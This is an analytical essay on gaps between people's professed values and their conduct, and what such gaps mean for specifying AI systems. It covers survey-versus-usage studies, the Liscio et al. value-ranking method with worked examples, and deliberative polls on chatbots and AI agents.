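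Insincerity need not explain all of this striking difference. An employer with one vacancy may be willing to hire any of ten applicants and still phone only two. To find out whether employers treat people fairly, one has to compare how often they call back black and white applicants with the same record. Pager and Quillian acknowledged that an employer may sincerely believe they would hire the person described in a survey, and then act differently when a young black man walks in.

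Jerolmack and Khan also draw on older work that questions whether people have a single "real" attitude. John Dean and William Whyte described a woman who told an interviewer that she believed in careful budgeting, then bought a dress outside her budget while shopping with a friend she felt competitive with. In their view, the purchase does not invalidate her opinion, and it makes no sense to ask which was her real attitude, because both depended on the situation. Charles Warriner studied a small community in Kansas whose residents publicly condemned alcohol, voted to keep the town dry and drank moderately at home. He thought their public position expressed loyalty to the community and was as genuine in its setting as the drinking was at home. The co-operative's vote may likewise have been partly a promise about how neighbours will behave in front of each other.

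Several sociologists replied to the article. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, call the question of whether attitudes match behaviour too narrow. They use interviews to learn about people's ideals, identities, emotions and imagined realities. They add that watching a situation doesn't show why people acted as they did. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*, wanted to moderate the critique, and *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) argues for studying culture with many methods. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, summarises one point from these replies, that talk is itself a kind of action and so deserves study in its own right.

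The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can reveal people's desires and moral expectations, and that some statements predict conduct well. The correlation between stated intentions to vote and actual voting, for example, can be as high as 0.85. They object to researchers who substitute talk for conduct without checking that one predicts the other. A developer who wants to forecast what the co-operative's members will write should take that objection seriously. But a developer also has to decide what the assistant should aim at, and people's ideals are relevant to that decision even if they predict conduct poorly.

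### How people describe their use of AI

Similar gaps appear when people describe how they work with AI. Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, in which it collaborates with them on a task, and 35% as automation, in which it performs the task directly. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified.

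Anthropic offers several possible explanations for this difference. The professionals may see their use as more collaborative than it is, or describe it inaccurately. But the difference could also arise without any such error. The professionals came from crowdworking platforms and may differ from the people in the usage data. They may use other companies' models for some tasks. They may also rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, so a conversation that looks like automation could be one stage of a joint effort.

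Another, simpler problem is that the interview figures are shares of people and the usage figures are shares of tasks. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations, and the 65% who describe their use as mainly augmentation collaborate in 60% of theirs. If the other 35% collaborate in 23% of theirs, the overall share of augmentation is 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23%, or about 47%. Everyone would have described their use correctly, but the difference between 65% and 47% would still look like a gap between words and conduct.

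The interviews with creative professionals are more informative because the same group both professed the value and admitted to not always living by it. All 125 mentioned wanting to remain in control of their work, and many acknowledged that the AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. These people had evidently noticed the gap themselves and were willing to talk about it.

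A researcher can remove the differences between samples only by linking people's answers to their own usage, which raises questions of consent. Anthropic did this for about 9,700 survey respondents in its June 2026 Economic Index report, sampling up to 20 sessions from each. The main report does not compare respondents' descriptions of their style of use with their actual sessions, so it cannot show whether the 2025 interviewees misjudged themselves.

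Anthropic compares the share of their work that survey respondents think AI could do on its own with the share of tasks in their occupation that it has already seen people do with Claude. The respondents' estimates were higher. Anthropic suggests that this may be because not everybody does every task in an occupation and because the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. The comparison is also between what AI could do and what people already use it for, so the difference is hardly a gap between values and conduct. Respondents' answers did correspond to their usage in one respect, as those who delegated more to Claude also thought that AI could do more of their work.

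### Six causes of a gap

A gap can have at least six causes, and each has different consequences for how an AI system should behave.

An apparent gap between what people say and what they do may be only a measurement error. Diaries, logs and memories can all be inaccurate in the ways the previous section described, and the comparison between interviews and usage shows how easily two sound figures can seem to conflict. When the gap is a measurement error, the researcher should correct the record and leave the specification unchanged.

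Most people think first of weakness of will. A smoker says every January that she wants to stop, and still buys a packet most days. Sheeran and Webb describe how habit, temptation and second thoughts stop people like her from acting on their intentions. People also simply forget. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% did when they had to divide their attention. In such cases the specification should follow the professed value, and the system should help people act on it when the time comes. If-then plans, in which people decide in advance what they will do when a particular situation arises, are a promising model. In a review of 94 studies, people who made such plans did about two-thirds of a standard deviation better than those who only formed an intention. Following such a plan, the co-operative's assistant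 could respond to any message that mentions a neighbour's illness by asking whether the neighbour knows.

A person who lacks the means to act on a value can look like someone who does not hold it. Suppose a man says that friendship matters to him but has seen no friends since March because he cares for his mother and cannot leave her alone. A calendar assistant that learned from his conduct would stop suggesting that he see anyone. It should instead continue to treat friendship as important to him and look for the help he needs to see friends, such as a neighbour who could sit with his mother for two hours. Sheeran and Webb note that acting on an intention can require time, resources and other people's co-operation, and that socioeconomic status appears to affect how closely behaviour follows intentions. A system that learned values from conduct alone would therefore tend to underestimate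 how strongly people with little time or money hold their values.

People's values may also conflict. The member who tells the neighbours on the staircase about the man's operation may care about his privacy but care more that he gets his shopping. Neither the vote nor a count of messages provides a rule for this case. The specification needs one that sets out which value takes priority and under what conditions, since a member who puts help before privacy after an operation may put privacy first after a bankruptcy.

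An employer may insincerely profess fairness because the law and his reputation require it, while having no intention of hiring black applicants. His statement is then worthless as evidence of what he values, but it would be perverse to build a recruitment system that follows his conduct. The applicants' claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on his values, so the standard has to come from outside him. Another employer with the same hiring record might sincerely believe he is fair and never have looked at the figures. A system that reports callback rates by race would help him see what he needs to see.

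Lastly, the professed value may be an ideal that the person has not yet reached. Unlike the smoker, this person may not be failing at anything they meant to do today. A new member of the co-operative who grew up in a family with no secrets may admire her neighbours' discretion and want to learn it. A specification can treat her ideal as something to work towards, with modest demands at first and a date for reviewing them. It shouldn't drop the ideal merely because she falls short. Sheeran and Webb cite research in which people with optimistic goals put in more effort and performed better than people with realistic ones, even though optimism can widen the gap between goals and behaviour.

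The causes often occur together. The smoker, for example, may lack both resolve and money for treatment. One cannot tell from the size of a gap which causes produced it. Even after identifying the cause, one must still explain why a person's words should guide an AI system in some cases and their conduct in others.

### The argument for following conduct

Someone who wants an AI system to learn from what people do can argue as follows.

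1. It costs little to say that something matters, whereas acting on it costs time, money or goodwill.
2. When people give up one thing for another, they show which they value more, provided that they know what they are doing and could do otherwise.
3. People with a value–action gap repeatedly act against the value they profess.
4. They therefore value it less than they say, and an AI system should follow their conduct.

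LaPiere's travels give this argument some support, because the businesses' replies poorly predicted how they treated the couple. Counting conduct also guards against flattery, because a community that trained an assistant only on its vote could congratulate itself on values that nobody has ever had to sacrifice anything for.

The main weakness is the proviso in premise 2. The man who cares for his mother could not do otherwise, so his empty calendar doesn't show how much he values his friends. The smoker knows what she is doing, but her addiction makes it doubtful how freely she does it. A defender can reply that her record should include more than her smoking. Perhaps she bought nicotine patches in March and now takes her breaks away from the other smokers. She also has to give something up to do these things, and they support what she says.

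This is a good reply, and it shows that conduct can support a professed value as well as undermine it. But the record now contains both packets and patches, and somebody must decide which of them express her values. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, her behaviour cannot settle this without some assumption about how she makes decisions. The obvious next step is to ask her, which means relying on her statements again. Dean and Whyte would go further and deny that there is a single answer to what she really values.

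The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Suppose an employer's record shows beyond doubt that he prefers white applicants. We would then know what he wants, but that gives an AI system no reason to help him get it. A defender might answer that statements are no better, since an employer who openly professes racism has no right to a racist recruitment system either. That is correct, and it limits both arguments, because neither what people say nor what they do can settle what they owe to others.

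### The argument for following considered statements

The rival argument gives authority to statements, but only to those that people have thought about.

1. People can examine their habits and impulses and judge which of them they want to act on.
2. A judgement that someone makes with the facts in view, time to think and no pressure to please others shows what they stand behind better than an act done in haste or for lack of an alternative.
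3. An AI system that acts for people should do what they stand behind.
4. When a considered statement conflicts with conduct, the system should therefore follow the statement.

This leads to a sensible result for the smoker. If she has thought it over and asked her shopping assistant to leave cigarettes off the list, the assistant should not add them just because she usually buys them.

One objection is that very few statements meet the conditions in premise 2. The co-operative's members voted without seeing any record of their messages or discussing how privacy might harm a neighbour who needs help, so by this argument their vote has little authority. But this only shows that they should reconsider the question, and gives no reason to rely on their habits instead.

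A more serious objection is that calm reflection can mislead. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which people who set goals in a calm state failed to allow for how they would feel when the time came to act. A healthy member may sincerely rank privacy above everything else, then change his mind the first time he comes home from hospital to an empty fridge. Here people's conduct may reflect something that their principles leave out. The reply is to have members look at the record before they make their statement, so that they can take this into account. This works only if they are willing to look. Sheeran and Webb discuss the "ostrich problem", in which people avoid checking their progress because they want to keep a good opinion of themselves.

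People who do look at their own conduct may also lower their standards to match it. A member who sees that he gossips could decide that privacy was never so important, and it would be hard to tell whether he had learned something or was making excuses. Sheeran and Webb note that people sometimes undermine their own intentions by finding justifications for not acting on them. There is no complete answer to this objection, but it helps if other people, particularly those he has gossiped about, can question his reasons.

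People should also be able to overrule their own earlier statements. Suppose the smoker told her assistant in January to refuse any order for cigarettes, and in March she insists on a packet. If the assistant always followed her considered statement, it would be overruling an adult about her own life. It can remind her of what she said, or hold the order for an hour if she agreed to that, but she must be able to cancel the arrangement.

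Overall, considered statements are the better guide to what an AI system should aim at, if people make them after facing their own conduct. Conduct often shows more clearly what people would have to give up to follow a rule and what they forgot to mention.

### What the 24 disclosures were

Suppose the co-operative's members now go through the 24 messages that the diaries recorded as disclosures, and each author explains what happened.

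| What the message turned out to be | Messages | Share of all 60 | Main cause of the apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way of arranging help for a neighbour | 15 | 25% | Conflict between privacy and care |
| Gossip that its author regrets | 6 | 10% | Weakness of will |
| Misclassified, with nothing private disclosed without permission | 3 | 5% | Measurement error |

Without the misclassified messages, the rate of disclosure falls from 40% to 35%. More importantly, only 10% of the messages were lapses by their authors' own standards. A developer who used the raw 40% to judge how much the members care about privacy would be badly wrong, and so would one who relied on the diaries or the vote alone. An assistant trained on the diaries would treat gossip and offers of help as the same habit and assist with both. An assistant that strictly enforced the vote would block the 6 messages their authors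 regret, but also the 15 that arranged help.

Those 15 messages can still be criticised. Some senders could have asked permission, or said that the man on the second floor needed shopping done without mentioning his operation. Others wanted to tell only the two neighbours with a car, and told everyone partly because the building has a single group chat. An assistant that suggested a shorter message to fewer people would serve both values better than members have on their own.

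The figure of 10% may also be too low. If members left one in three disclosures out of their diaries, as the previous section supposed, 12 messages would be missing. People are more likely to omit what embarrasses them, and if all 12 were gossip, the total would be 18 out of 72 messages, or 25%. The breakdown also relies on members' own explanations of their messages. "I was arranging help" is a comfortable explanation, and the neighbours whose health or money the messages mentioned might describe some of the 15 differently.

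## Measuring a mismatch and asking the person about it

The co-operative's members could explain their 24 messages only after somebody had noticed them. A volunteer could read 60 diary entries in an evening, but a town consulting more than a thousand residents needs a method for finding mismatches and deciding whom to ask about them. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. It ranks a person's values once from their choices and once from their written reasons, then measures how far apart the two rankings are. An AI system can then ask the person whether it has understood them.

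### Ranking values from choices and from reasons

The data come from a consultation on energy policy that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in April and May 2020. Each participant divided 100 points among six options. The municipality could take the lead (option 1), have residents generate their own energy (2), let the market decide (3), concentrate large-scale generation in a few places (4), invest in storage (5) or become a major energy supplier for the country (6). Participants could then write a reason for each option they had given points to.

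Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one reason, and together they wrote 3,229. Four annotators read them and noted which values each reason mentioned. They agreed on a list of 18 values, from which Liscio and colleagues kept five of the most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

Turning points into value scores requires knowing which values each option serves. Liscio and colleagues record this in a value–option matrix, a grid with a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with the same grid, in which a cell contains 1 if at least 20 of the written reasons named that value for that option. A value's score is the total points the person gave to the options marked 1 in its row. The ranking from reasons only counts how many of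 the person's reasons mention each value.

### A worked example

In the paper's own example, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| Value | Options that count towards it | Score from choices | Score after the correction described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70 | 70 |
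| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 10 + 20 + 0 = 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness ranks first in the choices, followed by cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership and self-determination. The paper's example stops there. The rest is added here and applies the paper's rules to an invented reason.

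Suppose the participant explains only the 30 points for letting the market decide and mentions only leadership, perhaps because they want companies to take charge. Leadership then comes first in the ranking from reasons, and the other four values tie for second.

Liscio and colleagues compare the two rankings using the Kemeny distance:

d = ½ × Σ |x(j,k) − y(j,k)|

Here x(j,k) is 1 if the first ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts k above j, and 0 if the two are tied. y(j,k) is defined the same way for the second ranking. The sum counts every pair in both orders, so the formula halves it. After halving, a pair adds 0 if the rankings agree about it, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 2 if they put the values in opposite orders. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20. The distance in the example is 12.

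The ranking from choices is then corrected with MC, the method's rule for conflicts between choices and reasons. Values that rank above the one the person named are assumed to have played no part in the choice, and their cells for that option are changed to 0. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points from option 3. Nature and landscape also ranks above leadership, but option 3 never counted towards it, so its score stays at 70. The correction reduces the distance to 9.

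| Pair of values | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and cost-effectiveness | 2 | 2 |
| Leadership and nature and landscape | 2 | 2 |
| Leadership and cooperation | 2 | 0 |
| Leadership and self-determination | 0 | 0 |
| Cost-effectiveness and nature and landscape | 1 | 0 |
| The five remaining pairs | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Two of the three points of improvement come from leadership overtaking cooperation. The third is a coincidence, because cost-effectiveness ties with nature and landscape at 70 points.

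Half of the original 12 points came from pairs in which the participant had mentioned neither value, so the distance counts silence as disagreement. Someone whose reasons mention none of the five values is at a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties, even though they haven't contradicted it.

The correction is also weaker than one might expect from a rule that favours reasons, because it only removes points from other values. Leadership still comes third, behind two values the participant never mentioned. More importantly, the correction treats every conflict as a mistake in the grid, when the person may have acted against a value they hold. If the co-operative applied the same rule to a member who passed on gossip and wrote that she did it out of concern, it would remove her other possible motives from the record. The co-operative would need to keep the uncorrected rankings, since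 its members want to discuss the conflicts.

### How well the rankings matched human judgement

The full method combines MC with two other rules. One handles conflicting reasons. If someone names leadership for option 1 and self-determination for option 2, the rule removes leadership from option 2 and self-determination from option 1. The other rule breaks ties in favour of a value the person mentioned.

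To test the rankings, two evaluators who knew the consultation read the points and reasons of a sample of participants. Without seeing the computed rankings, they judged which of two values mattered more to each person, or whether both mattered equally. They made 1,047 judgements and answered "don't know" in 281 of them. Both gave a definite answer on 269 comparisons but agreed on only 122 (45%, kappa 0.247). On those 122, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone.

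This ratio is less impressive than it sounds because the ranking from choices was a weak competitor. Every option counted towards cost-effectiveness, so it came first or tied for first for every participant, however they divided their points. Options 1 and 2 counted towards all five values, so points given to them raised every score equally and could not affect the order. Participants gave these two options an average of about 51 of their 100 points. The evaluators also judged only pairs drawn from rankings on which the methods differed, and they had read the written reasons. A ranking based on reasons alone did almost as well as the combined method. The test is better evidence that this grid was too coarse than that reasons reveal people's values better than choices do.

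The short list of values also leaves out a lot. Its five values account for 2,098 of the annotators' 4,433 labels, or 47%. If a participant cared mainly about distributing costs and benefits fairly, which the annotators found in 185 reasons, neither ranking would have shown it.

Giving priority to reasons is an assumption that the test could not confirm. Liscio and colleagues draw on Scheffler's account of valuing to argue that if people weigh their values before choosing, those values should appear in their explanations. They mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices rest on intuition rather than reasoning, but say they are not trying to model individual moral decisions. But participants wrote their reasons after dividing their points, so some may have chosen by instinct and then looked for a respectable explanation.

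### Going back to the person

The ranking rules first appeared in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, a 2022 conference paper. The later work adds a plan for asking people about their conflicts. The system first asks the person whether it has interpreted their reasons correctly, and they correct it if it hasn't. If the interpretation is right and the conflict is real, they can reflect on it and change their choices or add to their reasons. Since many participants won't have time for this, the system starts with those whose two rankings are furthest apart.

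Liscio and colleagues tested only the first part of this plan, in a simulation without contacting the participants. They trained a language model to recognise the five values in written reasons. In each round they selected the 39 participants with the largest distances. They then gave the model the labels that annotators had already assigned to these people's reasons, as if the participants had supplied them. The model and the resulting rankings improved no faster than when the researchers chose participants at random.

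The way the distance counts silence probably contributed to this result. The selected people had written fewer reasons than average, so their rankings from reasons were mostly ties and gave the model little to learn from. Counting only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders might work better. In the worked example, the distance would then be 6 before the correction and 4 after it.

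The simulation measured how fast a model learned to label text and how closely its rankings approached those of a model trained on all the labels. A real participant might have rejected the ranking altogether or changed their mind about the points, so the simulation does not show that asking the most inconsistent people is pointless.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same participants. It takes the estimated rankings and grids of the 876 people who had written reasons and sorts these people into groups that could share a set of priorities. The results ranged from one group to 45, many with a single member, depending on how far the researchers assumed people would compromise. The method treats the estimates as correct, so any error in a participant's estimates carries over into their grouping.

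Other researchers have shown people what a system inferred about them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, recorded participants' computer use in screenshots for at least four days and used language models to infer their motives. One inference was that a participant aspired to engage deeply with academic material but relied on AI when short of time, which is a value–action gap. In one test, nine participants rated the accuracy of statements about themselves from −3 to 3. Inferred motives averaged 1.30, compared with 1.72 for plain observations such as which timer someone used. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a test this small could easily miss a real difference.

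Some of the mistakes would matter in a diary study too. The software had observed one student only during spring break, and she felt that several of its statements described her at that moment rather than in general. Another participant read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed but didn't think the tension was bad for him, though he had briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. Anyone who tells a person about a mismatch should describe it and let the person judge whether anything is wrong.

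A person's agreement does not prove that the system is right, either. After 20 participants had chatted with an AI for a month, Yun and colleagues showed each of them two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and the other on the AI's predictions. Fifteen preferred their own chart and five preferred the AI's. Participants could read the AI's reasoning only afterwards, and Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation may sway people whether or not it is accurate. It is safer to ask for the person's own account before showing them the system's.

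### What a version with diaries would need

Liscio and colleagues measure a gap between two parts of the same survey, both of which are closer to professed values than to lived behaviour. Participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation did not record their daily conduct, and someone could give 40 points to residents generating their own energy without ever buying a solar panel. *How to build a campfire* (2026) describes a newer consultation in Utrecht with the same limitation. Residents there faced policy choices about the move away from natural gas, such as whether neighbourhoods should share the costs or each pay its own, and could explain what they chose. Researchers could compare these choices with the reasons, but the comparison would not show how the residents live.

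To use the method on diaries, the co-operative would first have to count acts instead of points. Points have a fixed total, but one member may send ten messages and another two, so the scores should be shares of each person's messages. Each member should also say in advance which values each kind of message serves, rather than start from a grid based on what other people wrote.

The grid would need negative numbers to show when a message goes against a value. The Dutch grid records only whether a value supports an option, a limitation that Liscio and colleagues acknowledge. A message about a neighbour's operation would therefore score 0 for privacy, the same as a message about the bins. The message about the operation should score −1 for privacy and, if it asks for help with the neighbour's shopping, 1 for care.

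The co-operative would also have to know how much the rankings vary by chance. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) sets out several tests of whether people's choices and their valuations of the same things reflect stable preferences. The simplest test checks whether both give the same result, but it works only if both are noisy in the same way, and the other tests also depend on assumptions about noise. A ballot and a diary are unlikely to be noisy in the same way. Members could rank their values twice, a few weeks apart, and keep diaries for two separate fortnights. If a member's own two rankings are 6 apart, a distance of 6 between her ranking and her diary may also be due to chance.

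Suppose a larger gap remains for a member who ranked privacy above helping others but twice told neighbours about someone's illness to find him help. A researcher could privately show her the two entries and her ranking and ask what she had in mind. She might reply that an entry is wrong, that she regrets the messages, that her ranking needs an exception for illness, or that she stands by both the ranking and the messages. The researcher should write her answer next to the original entries and change her ranking only if she asks.

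## What group deliberation adds

Members' private answers to a researcher about mismatches between their values and behaviour do not provide a single rule for the assistant. One member stands by having told everyone on the staircase about an operation, while another regrets doing much the same thing. The assistant cannot follow both, so the co-operative's members have to settle how it should treat such messages, though they could do so without deliberating.

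### Polls, bargains and votes on statements

The vote in which twenty-seven members agreed that neighbours' personal matters are private was a poll, which recorded what people thought when they arrived. Members could also bargain. Those who care most about privacy might accept announcements about illness if the others agree never to mention money. Both sides gain something, but nobody has to give a reason or change their mind, and the outcome depends largely on who would lose least without a deal.

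Deliberation requires members to explain themselves. The man on the second floor might say that he was glad of the help with the shopping but hated it when a stranger on the stairs asked about his operation. Neither side would have known this beforehand, and no poll or bargain would have revealed it.

Voting on statements falls in between. People write short statements, and others mark whether they agree. In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 1,103 participants in 69 countries gave their own views and voted on each other's ideas. Voting of this kind can turn up ideas the organisers never thought of. But a person who disagrees with a statement usually can't ask its author what it meant, and the author has no occasion to defend or reword it.

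Jasper Kenter and colleagues' Deliberative Value Formation model (2016), developed for decisions about the natural environment, explains why exchanging reasons might matter. It distinguishes transcendental values, the broad principles people carry between situations, from contextual values, which concern how much a particular thing matters in a particular setting. People often hold transcendental values without having worked out the contextual ones. On this model, participants in a discussion form values as well as report them, because they work out together what their principles imply for the case at hand. In the co-operative, "personal matters are private" might become "tell only the people who can help, and leave out the diagnosis".

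If members form some of their values in the meeting, a different facilitator or a different mix of people might have led them to different ones, and nobody could honestly present the result as what the co-operative had believed all along. Members could test for this effect by splitting into three groups of ten and giving each the same cases. If two groups allow messages that ask for help and the third forbids them, the co-operative hasn't yet settled whether to allow them.

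### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, the best-documented format, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford survey a sample of the public, have its members discuss the issue, and survey them again. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* sets out the reasoning. People seldom study public issues in depth because one person's opinion has so little effect on policy, and those who volunteer to speak are often unrepresentative. A random sample that deliberates under good conditions is meant to show what the whole public would think if it did the same.

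Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee checks these materials for balance. They discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, then question a panel of experts who disagree with each other. In the online version, software moderates the discussion. It queues speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes when someone is abusive. Before moving on, it asks the group whether it has discussed a proposal enough.

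In one such event, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy in 2021, while a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Participants did not all move towards the Democrats' positions, since Democrats became more open to new nuclear plants and most Republicans stayed wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

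The co-operative has only thirty members and can invite all of them, so it doesn't need random selection, but it does need balanced information and a facilitator. The information would include the members' own record and the arguments for and against sharing news. The facilitator should probably come from outside the building.

### The Meta forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the principles that should guide chatbots. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of discussion on 38 proposals. These covered questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, which sources it should rely on, whether it may say things that offend some people,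 and whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with it.

Some demands became milder. Before the event, 34% of American participants wanted a chatbot to announce that it was a bot with every response, and afterwards 19% did. In Spain the share fell from 22% to 6%. Many preferred a periodic reminder. Participants became stricter about privacy. The table shows how their ratings changed, on a scale from 0 to 10, for the proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if the person has not been informed.

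| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change in participants' average rating | Change in control group's average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 34% | 25% | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 45% | 38% | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 44% | 34% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, the answers of the control group, who had no discussions, shifted about half as much as those of people who had spent a weekend deliberating, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The difference was significant in the other three countries. Comparing only the participants' answers before and after would have overstated the effect of the discussions.

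Chang and colleagues describe the results as generalisable to each country's population, which is too strong. The participants came from panels that people join voluntarily. Of 16,344 people interviewed, about a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited did so. Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Meta also chose the countries, and it has a commercial interest in the answers. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country, a result that favours Meta but may also be a reasonable response to learning more.

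### Later forums on AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a similar forum, again with Meta, in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses in November 2025. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for recording only when the wearer asks for it rose 13 points, from 72.5% to 85.5%, while the share with no opinion fell by 8 points and the share opposed fell by 5. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people who arrived without a view, which fits Kenter's idea that deliberation forms values. The report compares participants with its control group only at the outset, so it does not show how much opinions would have changed without the discussions.

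Many participants worried about people who might not want the glasses to record them. The forum collected only opinions, so it does not show how many of these participants ask before filming strangers on their phones. The briefing had mixed success. The share of participants who could define an AI "hallucination", a false or invented output, rose from 38% to 55%, but the share who correctly identified what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

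A separate forum that month included several companies besides Meta, among them Microsoft and PayPal. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and more cautious about medical and financial ones, though safeguards such as requiring approval before a final action made them more open to these. On the choice between statements and conduct, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than inferring it from their location or language.

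Other public bodies and organisers have taken up narrower questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. It covered the proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. A civic assembly like this one ends with joint recommendations, while a deliberative poll ends with each person filling in a questionnaire. The co-operative needs a joint decision too, but it would be wise to give members a private questionnaire before they vote, because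 they may write down doubts they would not raise in front of a neighbour.

### Formats that begin with daily life

All of these forums gave participants proposals to discuss, whereas photovoice participants bring their own material. Caroline Wang and Mary Ann Burris developed the method in the 1990s with women in rural China. A facilitator gives residents cameras and talks with them about photographing people responsibly. The residents take pictures of their daily lives, choose a few that matter to them and explain these to the group. The group discusses what is happening in each picture, why the situation exists and what could be done about it. They often show the results to officials.

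Photovoice is good at revealing circumstances. A member of the co-operative might photograph the stairwell, where voices carry up four floors, or the one group chat that all news has to go through. Either picture could lead members to ask, without accusing anyone, why private matters spread so easily in their building. But the photographer chooses what to show, and few people will photograph themselves gossiping. The pictures would therefore be an even more selective record of conduct than the diaries.

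Arzberger and colleagues asked twelve researchers to keep diaries of language models' unsuitable responses, and developed a useful way of getting from an incident to a value. Participants asked what had happened, then why it mattered, then what was at stake. They reflected on their own before comparing interpretations, and the organisers gave them no list of values, so that they would not default to a word such as "fairness". One participant had asked a model for advice on handling distress in a study. The model suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would be untrue to the study's focus on lived experience. Describing the incident this way makes the value of care much more specific than a survey answer would.

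The workshops were about the models' failings, but one group ended up discussing its own habits. Concerned about sustainability, its members wanted to use the models less and to recognise when not to use them, and one suggested a daily limit. People may find it easier to examine their own conduct after criticising something else. The study cannot show how such shifts happened, because the researchers mainly analysed participants' diaries, notes and sketches and consulted the discussion transcripts only selectively.

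RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) describes an online session in July 2026 that began with testimony from faith leaders in Britain, Singapore and the United States. Afterwards, 39 participants wrote and voted on 84 statements using Pol.is, a tool that groups people by how they vote. A working group condensed the results into ten principles, and 17 people voted on these with 99 credits each. They used quadratic voting, in which casting n votes for an item takes n² credits. A participant could cast three votes for each of the ten principles, using 90 credits, or nine votes for a single principle, using 81 and leaving 18 for the others. The votes show how strongly people care as well as which side they are on. Privacy and protection from manipulation tied for first place with 62 votes each.

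Of 35 voters, 29 agreed that a community that builds AI on its members' data owes each member a look at their own record before anyone else sees it, a statement close to the co-operative's situation. The session also shows that voting on statements leaves out people's reasons. In one group, 18 of 21 voters thought that communities should be able to build or shape AI around their own values, compared with 4 of 13 in the other, where most passed rather than objected. In a discussion, somebody could have asked them why. The testimony consisted of what speakers chose to tell, so nobody could compare it with a record.

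### Whether deliberation changes what people do

Most of the evidence that deliberation changes people comes from survey answers, which are professed values. A few studies look at voting. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites research by Gastil and colleagues, which found that serving on a jury that reached a verdict made people somewhat more likely to vote later. The effect was indirect and depended partly on how deeply the jury had deliberated, which the researchers measured by the number of charges it considered. Fishkin and colleagues found that a face-to-face deliberative poll had an indirect effect on how participants intended to vote in a presidential election a year later, which they attribute to greater civic engagement.

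An intention to vote for someone is still a statement, even if it usually predicts the vote well. An indirect effect is also harder to establish than a difference between two groups, because researchers have to assume that nothing else raised both engagement and voting. The climate study applies the same kind of analysis to its 962 participants, who were surveyed again a year later. But the co-operative would learn little about gossip from even a large effect on voting, because voting is infrequent and people know about it well in advance, unlike gossip.

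The Meta forums measured something closer to everyday conduct: whether participants said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The share who had rose least in Germany, from 62% to 69%, and most in Brazil, from 62% to 74%. A 2024 forum on AI agents involved about 900 people in five other countries, including Turkey, where use of AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from the Stanford centre that houses the Lab.

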